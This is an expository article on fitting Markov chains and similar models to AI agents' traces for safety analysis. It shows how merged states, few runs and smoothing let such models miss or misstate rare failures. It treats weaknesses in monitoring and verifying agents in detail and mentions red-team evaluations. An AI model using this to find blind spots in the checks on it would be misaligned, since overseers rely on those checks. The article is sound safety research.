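# When a model learned from an AI system's behaviour misleads its safety analysis

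## Behaviour models learned from traces, and the safety claims drawn from them

A behaviour model is a simplified description of the situations a system can be in and how it moves between them over time. Engineers have long written such models by hand for systems such as network protocols and airbags, and used them to work out whether or how often the system reaches a dangerous condition. Few people would trust a handwritten model of a modern AI system, so analysts use an algorithm to fit a small model to recordings of the system or its responses to queries. They then look for unsafe behaviour in this learned model instead of in the system itself.

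A safety claim about a system is calculated using only the learned model, so it can be true of the model but false of the system, without any visible sign. For example, the model can match the recordings closely and still lack the rare failure that the analysis was meant to find.

### Why analysts replace the system with a model

Much of the recent work concerns language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses an action such as running a command, observes the result and chooses again. Proving properties of these agents directly is difficult. Koohestani (2025) points out in *AgentGuard* that formal verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so the computation required by every known method grows explosively in the worst case, and that current language models are too large to verify exhaustively.

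Exact answers exist for small cases. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a hand-written model of the task. The method queries the language model for its action in every state it can reach, keeps only the transitions that follow from those actions, and passes the resulting model to a checking program. This requires a hand-written environment with a manageable number of states and an agent that looks only at the present state. An agent with a long conversation history and internet access meets neither condition.

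The obvious alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures, which is called statistical model checking. This is difficult when failures are rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of a failure rate that assurance must justify, and the usual target for critical computer-controlled systems is below one failure in a billion. Testing alone cannot support figures like these. Engineers have traditionally supplemented it with a near-complete understanding of how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

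An analyst can inspect every state of a learned model and compute any probability they want from it. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) notes that the same model can also answer new questions without fresh sampling. But the model is learned from the same kind of runs that testing uses, and learning adds assumptions about how to generalise from those runs but no further observations.

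### The basic terms

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and observations from one run of a system. In one trace, an agent that repairs software bugs might read a file, write a patch, run the tests, see two of them fail, write another patch, run the tests again and see them pass. Raw traces rarely repeat, because each has its own file names, code and error messages. A state abstraction is a rule that maps each detailed situation to one of the model's few states. For the repair agent, it might sort every situation under "no patch", "untested patch", "tests failed" or "tests passed", whatever the bug.

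In a Markov chain, the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose that after a failed test the agent writes a new patch 80% of the time and gives up 20% of the time. The chain applies the same figures to the first failed test and the fifteenth, although a real agent may well behave differently by then.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which an action is chosen at each step, so the probabilities depend on both state and action. In Koohestani's example, the agent chooses a tool that runs a test suite, and the suite then passes, fails or times out. An MDP's failure probability depends on how actions are chosen, so analysts compute its highest and lowest values over every possible way of choosing them. That range covers only the actions and outcomes in the model.

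The simplest kind of automaton lists which moves can follow which, without probabilities. One for the repair agent might allow "commit the change" only after "tests passed". *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovers such automata from agents' logs and observes that the logs provide only positive examples. They record what the agent did but don't list what it cannot do.

A surrogate is a learned model that quickly predicts the outcome of a slow simulation or test. For instance, a neural network trained on several thousand simulated drives might predict in a millisecond how close a car will come to the vehicle ahead, which takes the simulator minutes to compute. A surrogate need not have states or steps, but as with models that do, it matters whether the examples it learned from included the dangerous cases.

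### From recordings to a claim

Learning a behaviour model starts with collecting traces. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) ran a penetration-testing agent, which attacks computers to find their weaknesses, 20 times against each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, and learned one Markov chain per machine. The usual learning algorithms assume that the runs are independent and that the length of a recording does not depend on what happens in it. If an operator cuts a log short whenever the agent starts to look dangerous, the second assumption fails and the log omits the endings that matter most.

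Next the analyst maps each recorded situation to a state. In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) worked with a water treatment system whose logs held 25 sensor readings and 26 variables from the control software, most of them decimal numbers. Almost every moment in such a log is unique, so they replaced the numbers with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. In their simplest illustration, the question is whether a counter exceeds 1, so a run of 0, 1, 2, 2 becomes no, no, yes, yes. In ATLAS, a language model does this mapping by sorting commands and their outputs into categories.

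Estimating the transitions is then mostly counting and dividing. In an example from *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), 31 of 184 recorded moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so the chain gives that transition a probability of 16.85%. Some algorithms also decide during this step which points in the traces count as the same state.

The analyst now states a property, such as "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001", and checks it against the model. Probabilistic model checking does this by computing the exact probability of a stated event in the model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe its use in industries whose safety standards specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. One early application compared two airbag designs against such standards. The calculation is exact, but if the numbers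 in the model came from a handful of runs, the result still rests on rough estimates.

A result about the learned model needs careful wording when it is restated as a claim about the real system. When the property fails in the model, Wang and colleagues run the real system again to check whether the failure is genuine. When the property holds, they present the model with the verdict and claim only that the system satisfies the property if the model is correct. This is why they put "verify" in quotation marks in their title. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues face the same limit in a simple case. After watching the agent take over a machine, they ask whether the attack always works. In their chain, all observed paths appear to end in success. That is a weaker claim than "always", and much weaker given that it rests on 20 runs.

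### Where the practice came from

The present approach to learning Markov models in order to check them dates from work by Mao and colleagues at Aalborg University around 2011 and 2012. They wanted to spare engineers the effort of writing accurate models, especially for old software and bought-in components without proper documentation. They extended ALERGIA, an existing algorithm that arranges traces in a tree and merges branches with similar futures, from Markov chains to MDPs. Their test case was a simulated slot machine. Because they had written the machine themselves, they could compare the learned model's results with the true ones, which is impossible when the true model is unknown.

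By 2016, researchers had begun to question the practice of learning models from traces. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) examined how fast the learned models converge when traces are limited, and whether learning them is worth the effort when plain sampling is available.

The use of behaviour models learned from traces on language-model agents is recent. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents. Of the 38 studies they included, 13 rest on temporal logic and one, ProbGuard, on a probabilistic model. The count is somewhat low, because a repeat of their search in September found eleven eligible papers missing from the list, including AgentGuard, which they mention but did not include. ATLAS and *Automata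 from Agent Traces* both appeared in August, after the main search. Even with these additions, only a handful of papers apply the method to agents, and their purposes differ. ATLAS uses it mainly to explain what an agent does, while ProbGuard uses it to raise warnings as the agent runs. These papers do not provide evidence that a learned model supports a claim about an agent's rare failures.

### A three-state example

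A three-state chain is enough to show the central problem. An agent is "working", "finished" or "unsafe". At each step from "working", it stays there with probability 0.9, finishes with probability 0.099 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.001. It never leaves "finished" or "unsafe".

Let *x* be the probability that a run now in "working" eventually becomes unsafe. At the next step the agent either becomes unsafe, with probability 0.001, or is back where it was, with probability 0.9. So

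*x* = 0.001 + 0.9*x*, which gives *x* = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

A run spends ten steps in "working" on average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming unsafe at each step makes one run in a hundred unsafe. Larger chains need the same calculation in matrix form. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits agents' traces to chains with one final state for success and one for failure, uses *Q* for the table of transition probabilities among the states that are not final. The matrix (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each of those states. Multiplying each state's expected visits by the chance of moving from it directly to "unsafe", then adding the results, gives the probability that a run ends there. In the example, *Q* is the single number 0.9, so the expected number of visits is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the probability is again 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

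Suppose an analyst who does not know these numbers records 20 runs, as many as ATLAS used for each machine. The probability that all 20 end safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If they do, the count for the last transition is zero, and the learned chain is roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Real system | Learned from runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "working" to "working" | 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| "working" to "finished" | 0.099 | about 0.1 |
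| "working" to "unsafe" | 0.001 | 0 |
| Eventually unsafe | 0.01 | 0 |

The checker correctly assigns probability zero to any event absent from the model. When the real system can produce a failure that the model does not contain, that is a missed failure. Some tools leave such transitions out by design. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats unobserved transitions as absent so that the model reflects only what the agent has done. This suits one of its purposes, spotting runs that depart from past behaviour, but the resulting zero is not a safety result.

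A learned chain that omits the failure can also pass an accuracy test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* holds back half of its traces and compares them with the fitted chain on one curve, the probability of having succeeded within *d* steps. The largest gap across seven simulated agent frameworks was 0.053, which is a good result for the questions about success that the paper addresses. In the three-state example, the true curve is 0.99 × (1 − 0.9^*d*) and the learned one is 1 − 0.9^*d*. These never differ by more than 0.01, so even a test that allowed gaps of only 0.02 would accept the chain that omits the failure.

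### Models that can support "never"

An analyst can conclude that something never happens by using an over-approximation, a model that contains every behaviour of the real system and perhaps more. For example, if a robot arm's motor can move it at most ten centimetres per step, an engineer can divide the workspace into cells and draw a transition between any two cells that lie within ten centimetres of each other. The model then includes many transitions that the arm's controller will never use, but it also includes every move the arm does make. Every real run therefore follows some path through the model, so if no path leads from the starting cell to the place where a person stands, the arm cannot get there. This argument requires no traces, but it does require the ten-centimetre limit to be correct.

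The same idea works for learned controllers when a full description of their surroundings exists. Vinzent (2023) describes a method that proves a neural network's decisions safe by over-approximating the situations they lead to. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* explains that, for each possible transition between abstract states, a solver determines whether the controller would take it in at least one concrete situation. The resulting model omits a transition only when the solver has ruled out every such situation, whereas a model learned from traces omits a transition because nobody recorded it.

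Over-approximations can raise false alarms. Each step on a path through the model may be possible in some run of the real system, even though no single run can perform them all in order. A failure that appears in the model but cannot occur in the real system is called a spurious counterexample. Spurious counterexamples waste effort, and analysts remove them by splitting the states that caused them. They do not undermine a conclusion that a failure never occurs, because removing false paths leaves all the real ones in place.

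A learned model can include behaviour that the system doesn't have and also miss behaviour that it does have. Suppose that one trace shows a guest logging in, opening the file browser and closing it, and another shows an administrator logging in, opening the browser and deleting a file. If the state abstraction has a single state for "file browser open", the learned model lets a guest delete files. No trace shows this, and the system may well forbid it. The model also lacks anything the administrator might do that nobody recorded, such as deleting the wrong directory after a timeout. In their study of whether to learn models at all, Wang and colleagues write that a model that is too general produces spurious counterexamples, and that results from a model that leaves out relevant behaviour are untrustworthy.

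In their water-treatment paper, Wang and colleagues show that if the number of traces is unbounded, a property that holds in the learned chain also holds in the system with probability 1. The proof relies on the learning algorithm converging to the true chain, which assumes independent traces from a system that a Markov chain can describe. Wang and colleagues say that traces are limited in practice and that nothing guarantees the convergence has happened. So the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it doesn't help an analyst judge a model learned from the 20 or 2,000 runs at hand.

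### Three sources of error

A learned model can mislead because its states merge different situations, because its probabilities are estimated from too few runs, or because the system now operates under different conditions from those in which the traces were collected. The three-state chain can have all three problems if its "working" state groups different situations together.

Suppose that in one run out of ten the agent has permission to change a live database. At each step of those runs, it becomes unsafe with probability 0.01, finishes with probability 0.09 and keeps working with probability 0.9. In all other runs it cannot become unsafe, and at each step it finishes with probability 0.1 and keeps working with probability 0.9. Averaged over all runs, the probabilities are the same as before (0.9 for continuing, 0.099 for finishing and 0.001 for becoming unsafe), so the old answer of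 1% is still right for the whole collection. But the agent becomes unsafe in 10% of the runs with database access and in none of the others. Merging the two kinds of run hides this difference, and more traces of the same kind would make the average more precise without revealing it. Merging can also inflate a risk, as it did for the guest with the file browser.

Having too few runs is a separate problem. Of 20 recorded runs, about two will have database access, and there is still an 82% chance that all 20 end safely. Using finer states does not help, and can make the problem worse by dividing the same few observations among more transitions. Recording more runs does help, as long as they come from the same conditions.

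The conditions may then change. If the operator decides to grant database access in every run, the risk rises from 1% to 10%, but a chain learned from the old traces still gives 1%, however many traces there were. Koohestani and colleagues list new prompts, new tools and new environments among the things that alter agents' behaviour. How much of the old work remains usable depends partly on how the analyst defined the states. If "working, has database access" had been a separate state, with enough failures recorded from it, the analyst could already have estimated the 10% risk from the old traces, but nobody can recover that figure from the merged state.

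## Choosing the model's states: what merging situations hides

Merging the runs with and without database access hid where the risk lay, but merging is harmless when all the situations inside a state have the same probability of moving to each of the model's states, a condition called lumpability. Suppose the repair agent's tests fail on a sorting bug in one run and on a date bug in another. If the agent writes a new patch 80% of the time and gives up 20% of the time in both cases, a single "tests failed" state can stand for both. If it gives up 5% of the time on sorting bugs and 60% of the time on date bugs, the next step depends on the type of bug, which the state leaves out.

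The Markov assumption then fails, because the present state no longer contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. An analyst who chooses states therefore makes a claim about how the system behaves, usually before estimating any probabilities.

### What each way of choosing states discards

The oldest method is to ask an expert which questions matter. ProbGuard's predicates, such as whether the stove is on, work this way. The resulting states are easy to read, and the expert can make sure they include the danger in question. But if nobody thought to ask whether a pan is on the stove, the model treats an empty stove and one with a pan of hot oil on it as the same.

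A language model can take over the expert's job. In ATLAS, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it also merges categories that seem similar in meaning, even though they may differ in their consequences. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, drove the agent and sorted its traces, so a distinction it fails to make when acting may also be missing from the categories. More detail can be lost when the analyst simplifies the finished chain for human readers. In one case Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced 41 states to 7, and a step that mattered for success, reading a particular file, was also merged into a group of exploratory steps.

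In clustering, the analyst describes each step by a few features, encoded as numbers, and an algorithm groups steps whose features are close. If the features are the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and the error code, then deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database can have identical features.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) replaces an agent's long history with a short summary, and counts the summary as sufficient if the agent performs its tasks as well as before. It does not require the agent to behave the same way, because many tasks can be completed in several ways. This standard is reasonable for running an agent efficiently but too weak for safety analysis, because one way of completing a task may switch off a backup that another leaves alone.

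### State merging and its compatibility test

The ALERGIA algorithm, which Mao and colleagues extended to MDPs, uses the traces to decide which situations to merge. It starts with a tree that has one node for each distinct beginning of a trace and a count of the traces that share it, so at first it merges only identical histories. It then compares nodes in pairs and merges those that pass a compatibility test.

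To pass, two nodes must end in the same observation, and their recorded futures must look alike. Say that the traces took a certain action *n*₁ times at one node and *n*₂ times at the other, and that a certain outcome followed *f*₁ and *f*₂ times. The test requires

|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < (√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) × √(½ ln(2/*ε*))

for every action and outcome, and then repeats the comparison for the nodes that follow. The setting *ε* lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values allow more merging.

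This is the only method so far that checks anything like lumpability, but it is lenient when data are scarce. Suppose the traces pass through one node 10,000 times without a failure, and through another 20 times with 2 failures. The observed failure rates are 0 and 10%. Even at *ε* = 1, the strictest setting, the right-hand side is (0.01 + 0.224) × 0.589, or about 0.138. The difference of 0.1 is smaller, so the failure counts don't prevent the merger. If the nodes otherwise match, the merged state has 2 failures in 10,020 visits, a rate of 0.02%, and the model no longer distinguishes the dangerous situation from the ordinary one. At *ε* = 0.05, which is within the range that Mao and colleagues' search selected for their smaller slot machines, the test would allow the merger even if the second node had 6 failures in 20 visits.

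If the traces contain no instance of an action at one of the nodes, the comparison for that action passes automatically. Mao and colleagues treat two nodes as compatible unless there is evidence against it. This keeps models small, and they show that with unlimited data the algorithm still recovers the true structure of any system that meets its assumptions. With limited data, the rule tends to merge rarely visited situations into common ones, whereas a search for rare failures needs them kept separate.

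Analysts usually choose *ε* with a score that rises with the model's fit to the traces and falls with the number of states. Mao and colleagues look for the best value with a search that works only if the score has a single peak. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in their study of whether to learn models at all, found that the score can go up and down as *ε* changes, so the search may stop at the wrong value. They used a genetic algorithm instead, which combines candidate models and keeps the best. The effect of *ε* can also depend on the formula, so a setting copied from one paper may not suit another. In the version that Wang, Sun and colleagues describe, a larger *ε* means more merging.

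State merging also cannot distinguish situations with the same visible history, however much data it has. Mao and colleagues built a variant of their slot machine in which the second reel has two kinds of bar that look identical but affect the odds on the other reels differently. After a bar on each of the first two reels, the third shows a bar with probability 0.30 if the second reel's bar is of one kind and 0.05 if it is of the other. Because the algorithm builds its states from visible history, the learned model has a single state for both cases. The highest chance of completing three bars from there was 0.30 in the real machine but between 0.03 and 0.07 in the learned models, even though the largest data sets held five million symbols. The same models approximated the overall chances of each prize and the best expected winnings well, so an analyst who compared only those totals would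 have had no reason to suspect the merged state.

### Twenty failures in a row

A merged state can seem conservative and still hide a danger, even with unlimited data. In a small example, an agent repeatedly attempts a task. An attempt fails with probability 0.05 after a success, 0.3 after one failure and 0.9 after two or more failures in a row. The analyst learns a chain with only two states, "last attempt succeeded" and "last attempt failed".

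The second state merges attempts that follow one failure with attempts that follow two or more. Of every 100 attempts made after exactly one failure, 30 fail. Each of those 30 starts a stretch of attempts made after two or more failures, and a stretch lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 attempts on average, which makes 300 in all. The learned probability of failing after a failure is therefore

(100 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.9) / 400 = 0.75.

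The chain overestimates the probability that a success is followed by a run of five failures, giving 0.05 × 0.75⁴ = 0.0158 when the true probability is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.0109. For a run of twenty, it underestimates the probability, giving 0.05 × 0.75¹⁹ = 0.00021 when the true value is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.00225.

| Failures in a row after a success | True probability | Two-state chain | Chain divided by truth |
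|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0150 | 0.0375 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0109 | 0.0158 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0038 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.00225 | 0.00021 | 0.09 |

The chain puts the probability of another failure at 0.75 after every failure, but the true probability is 0.3 after the first and 0.9 after each later one. It therefore overstates the risk of short streaks, but its later underestimates compound, so it understates the risk of streaks of eight or more. An analyst who checked it against streaks of five would conclude that it overstates the risk. If the real danger is twenty failures in a row, perhaps because a queue overflows or an account locks, the chain gives about a tenth of the true risk.

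More data would not help, because the figure of 0.75 is already exact. Three quarters of the attempts that follow a failure do fail. The chain also has the correct overall failure rate (one attempt in six) and average streak length (four failures), so checking either would not reveal a problem. The figure of 0.75 depends on the mix of situations in the traces as well as on the agent. If an operator had always stepped in after a third failure, the figure for the same agent would have been 0.44.

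Splitting the state into "one failure" and "two or more failures" fixes this, making the chain exact for streaks of any length. State merging can find this split by itself, because the number of past failures can be read from the traces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mean this when they say that ALERGIA can infer hidden states from non-Markovian observations. But at *ε* = 0.05, if every trace starts as though after a success, the compatibility test would typically need about 800 traces to tell the two situations apart, and ATLAS had 20 per machine.

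### Do agents depend on their past failures?

The numbers in the example are invented, but experiments on language models find the same kind of dependence. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household controlled by typed commands. The agent completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed commands, and 6.7% when failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks cause both more failed commands and more failed tasks, so this comparison alone does not show that the history affects success.

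They therefore paused runs partway and continued each with different histories, keeping the condition of the household and the number of actions left the same. Inserting one failed command with its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and inserting three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the rate, but the error content accounted for an extra 1.9 to 3.8 points. A state that records only the condition of the household would merge these runs, although their chances of success differ. The effect is far smaller than the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 in the example, and it concerns one model in one environment.

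How much history a state needs to include may also depend on the language model that drives the agent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger ones. Models that reason step by step before answering were unaffected. An analyst could therefore need a state for past errors with one model but not with another, which is a reason to retest the abstraction after a model swap.

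### TraceToChain and its two tests of fit

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain in April 2026. It is one of the few methods for agents that include a test of their own states. TraceToChain describes each step by features, which can be simple rules (tool type, retry flag, error code) or the output of a language encoder applied to the agent's written reasoning. It then groups the steps by Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. It chooses the number of groups by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each step is to its own group than to the nearest other one. Both criteria depend on how similar the steps look, not on what happens after them.

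The transition probabilities come from counts, with one imaginary observation added to each possible move so that no estimate is zero. If the chain has *m* intermediate states and two final ones, and the traces contain *c*ᵢ moves from state *i*, of which *c*ᵢⱼ go to state *j*, the estimate is (*c*ᵢⱼ + 1)/(*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2). With *m* = 6, a state with 100 recorded moves and no failure gets a failure probability of 1/108, or 0.9%, solely because of the added observation.

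The procedure then accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. The second uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to check whether a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states, would describe the traces better. AIC selects the larger model only if the gain in log-likelihood exceeds the number of extra parameters.

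A controlled study shows why the procedure needs both tests. On 30 sets of 300 traces from a true first-order chain, the combined procedure accepted every set. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, where the Markov assumption is false by construction, the success-time test rejected none and the AIC comparison rejected all 15. So a chain can predict when successes happen and still be wrong about how the system reaches them. The success-time test also excludes failed runs, so it provides no evidence about when failures happen. Even for successes it is fairly insensitive. With 100 successful runs, it cannot reject a chain unless the two curves differ by at least about 0.14 at some point.

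The AIC comparison needs many traces to detect a failure of the Markov assumption. In a chain with ten intermediate states and two final ones, each intermediate state has 11 free probabilities, which makes 110 in total. A second-order chain has up to 10 × 10 × 11 = 1,100, so it must improve the log-likelihood by more than 990 to get the better AIC score. ATLAS has 20 runs per machine of at most 20 turns each, which gives at most 400 steps. With 12 possible next states, the largest gain any model could achieve on 400 steps is 400 × ln 12, or about 994. With so few steps, the comparison would almost never reject a ten-state chain, however badly the Markov assumption failed. The two ATLAS chains whose sizes Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report were larger, with 41 and 57 states.

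Some harmful mergers, including the one in the database example, pass both tests even with unlimited data. The agent is equally likely to keep working with or without access, so a long spell of work doesn't indicate whether it has access. Using the last two states instead of one to predict the next therefore makes no difference, and successes come at the same pace in both kinds of run.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes another test that can detect this merger. If repeated runs of the same task share a hidden condition, all of them will succeed together more often than independent runs would. In the database example, suppose an analyst runs each task ten times, with access staying the same across those runs. All ten runs end safely for 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 93.5% of tasks. Independent runs with a 1% risk each would give 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%. This small gap reveals a difference between tasks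 that the analyst could not find by studying the order of steps.

TraceToChain also passed its tests on the held-out traces from the simulated frameworks, with a smallest *p*-value of 0.78. Those traces came from known Markov chains with some noise added to the features, so the result shows that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not whether real agents resemble one. Nobody has yet run the same held-out test on raw traces from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, or τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves this to future work because those traces first need stable definitions of the step features. It also advises analysts not to draw reliability figures from a chain that fails a test until they have divided the traces, changed the features or chosen a richer kind of model.

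### Grouping a network's hidden states

An analyst with access to a model's internals can define states by the network's activity instead of its visible actions. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this for three open language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one of them, the activity for a single token (a word or part of a word) consists of 131,072 numbers. *LUNA* compresses the activity, divides the compressed space into a grid or clusters, and counts transitions between the resulting states. It then scores each state, for example by the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it, and uses the scores to flag false answers, faulty code, adversarial inputs and unusual writing styles.

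They tried 180 settings on ten combinations of task and model. They measured detection as the probability that the method ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and the best settings scored from 0.65 to 0.90. These figures cover only the settings whose transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases, which were 20% to 64% of the total.

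LUNA also examines which measures of a model's quality predict whether it will be useful. Song and colleagues correlated 12 measures with detection performance. Only semantic preciseness, which measures how closely a state's score matches the cases inside it, tracked performance throughout, with correlations from 0.81 to 1.00. Perplexity, which measures how well the model fits the distribution of its training sequences, had correlations from 0.37 to 0.90 in nine of the ten combinations and −0.08 in the other. Correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.42 for coverage, which reflects how many states in new data were absent from the training data, and from −0.38 to 0.48 for succinctness, the degree of compression.

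Preciseness did well partly because, for false answers and faulty code, the detector's output is an average of the same state scores. Preciseness also requires labelled examples of bad outputs, so an analyst cannot compute it for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. Coverage needs no labels, and an analyst worried about missing behaviour might choose it, but in this study better coverage values sometimes went with worse detection.

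Hidden states can also fail to form usable groups. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small networks on sequences from a process with four known states, then clustered the networks' activity into four groups and compared the transitions between groups with the true ones. The error was 0.114 when the visible symbols gave clear clues about the state and 0.360 when they gave weak ones. Random labels gave an error of 0.359, so in the weak case the clusters recovered the transitions no better than random labels did. The networks still predicted the next symbol almost as well as theoretically possible in every case, so accurate prediction did not guarantee that an analyst could recover usable states from a network's activity.

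The study uses an untrained network as a control, and analysts of real models could do the same. With clear clues, the untrained network gave an error of 0.120, almost the same as the trained one. The inputs and the network's design were enough to produce the apparent structure, so it was not evidence of anything the network had learned.

### Checks on a state abstraction

These experiments suggest several checks to run before computing any safety figure from a learned chain.

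- For each state near the danger, list the raw situations inside it and compare what happened next, separated by number of past errors, permissions, task and time since the start. A large difference is a reason to split the state.
- Compare first- and second-order chains, preferably on traces that played no part in the fitting. Work out beforehand whether the number of traces is large enough for the comparison to reject anything.
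- Compare the chain with the traces on the quantity that the safety claim is about. In the streak example, 2,000 attempts made after a success should lead to about four or five streaks of twenty failures, while the two-state chain predicts fewer than one.
- Repeat some tasks many times and see whether successes and failures bunch together by task.
- Rebuild the model with different features, a different number of states and a different merging threshold. If the computed risk moves by a factor of ten, the abstraction is producing much of the answer.
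- If the states come from inside a network, run the same procedure with shuffled labels and with an untrained network.

Most of these checks depend mainly on common behaviour, so a chain can pass them even when one of its rare states is badly wrong. Suppose the traces visit one state of the ten-state chain only three times. Those visits can add at most 3 × ln 12, or about 7.5, to the log-likelihood, however strongly the next step from that state depends on the past. The second-order chain needs a gain of more than 990. Comparing the raw situations does not help either, because three visits are too few to divide into groups. A dangerous state that no trace has reached has no effect on any of the checks.

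## Estimating probabilities when failures are rare or never seen

Suppose an analyst records 30 runs of an agent and none of them fails. The observed failure rate is zero, but an agent that fails 5% of the time would complete 30 runs without a failure about one time in five. The analyst therefore needs to know the highest failure rate that is still plausible given those 30 runs.

### What clean runs support

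If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* runs all end safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls as *p* rises, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is 9.5% for 30 clean runs and 13.9% for 20, the number ATLAS recorded per machine. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the probability of seeing at least one failure in those runs would be more than 95%. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed. In their example, doctors want to test a therapy that might protect against the permanent hearing loss that the cancer drug cisplatin causes in up to 31% of patients. If seven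 patients receive both the drug and the therapy and none loses hearing, the doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the added therapy is below 31%.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires. For "at most 1 in 10,000", that number is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. For small *p*, the number is close to 3/*p*, so "at most one in a million" requires about three million clean runs.

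If one run fails, the number of runs needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 29,956 to about 47,400. The system also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. The chance that all 29,956 runs end safely is only 22% if the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, and 74% if it is 1 in 100,000.

These figures assume independent runs. In the database example, one task in ten gives the agent access to a live database. If the analyst runs three tasks ten times each, all 30 runs end safely with probability 82%, compared with 74% for 30 independent runs at the same average risk, so seeing no failures is weaker evidence of safety. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, 30,000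 runs count as about 15,800 independent runs. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Thirty clean runs are almost as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 20,000 (the ratio is 0.9985), so they barely distinguish the two rates. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 46,049 clean runs.

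### Unseen transitions: zero or an invented number

A learned chain needs a probability for every transition, including those that never occurred in the traces. Frequency estimation, which counts and divides, assigns zero probability to unseen transitions, as it did for "working" to "unsafe" in the three-state example.

The imaginary observation that TraceToChain adds to each possible move is a case of Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number *α*, usually 1, to the count of every possible transition. If state *i* has *k*ᵢ possible successors and the traces contain *n*ᵢ moves from it, of which *n*ᵢⱼ go to state *j*, the estimate is

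(*n*ᵢⱼ + *α*) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ*α*).

Every possible transition now has a probability above zero, provided the analyst knows which transitions are possible, which cannot be determined from the traces alone. Including an impossible transition adds a danger that the system does not have, and a possible transition still has probability zero if the analyst leaves it out. ProbGuard relies on rules from domain experts to identify the possible transitions, such as the rule that a car cannot reach its destination after a collision.

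In the three-state example, 20 clean runs contain about 200 moves from "working", of which 20 lead to "finished" and none to "unsafe". With *α* = 1, the smoothed probabilities are 21/203 for finishing and 1/203 for becoming unsafe. The chance of eventually becoming unsafe is then 1/(21 + 1), or 4.5%, whereas the true value is 1%. An agent that could never become unsafe would get the same 4.5% from 20 clean runs. The 95% upper limit for 20 clean runs is 13.9%, so 4.5% is also too low to serve as a cautious upper limit.

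The invented risk also depends on how many states the model has. Suppose the analyst describes the same 20 runs as ten stages in a fixed order, with a possible failure at each stage. Each stage has 20 visits and a smoothed failure probability of 1/22, so the estimated chance of failing somewhere is 1 − (21/22)^10, or 37%.

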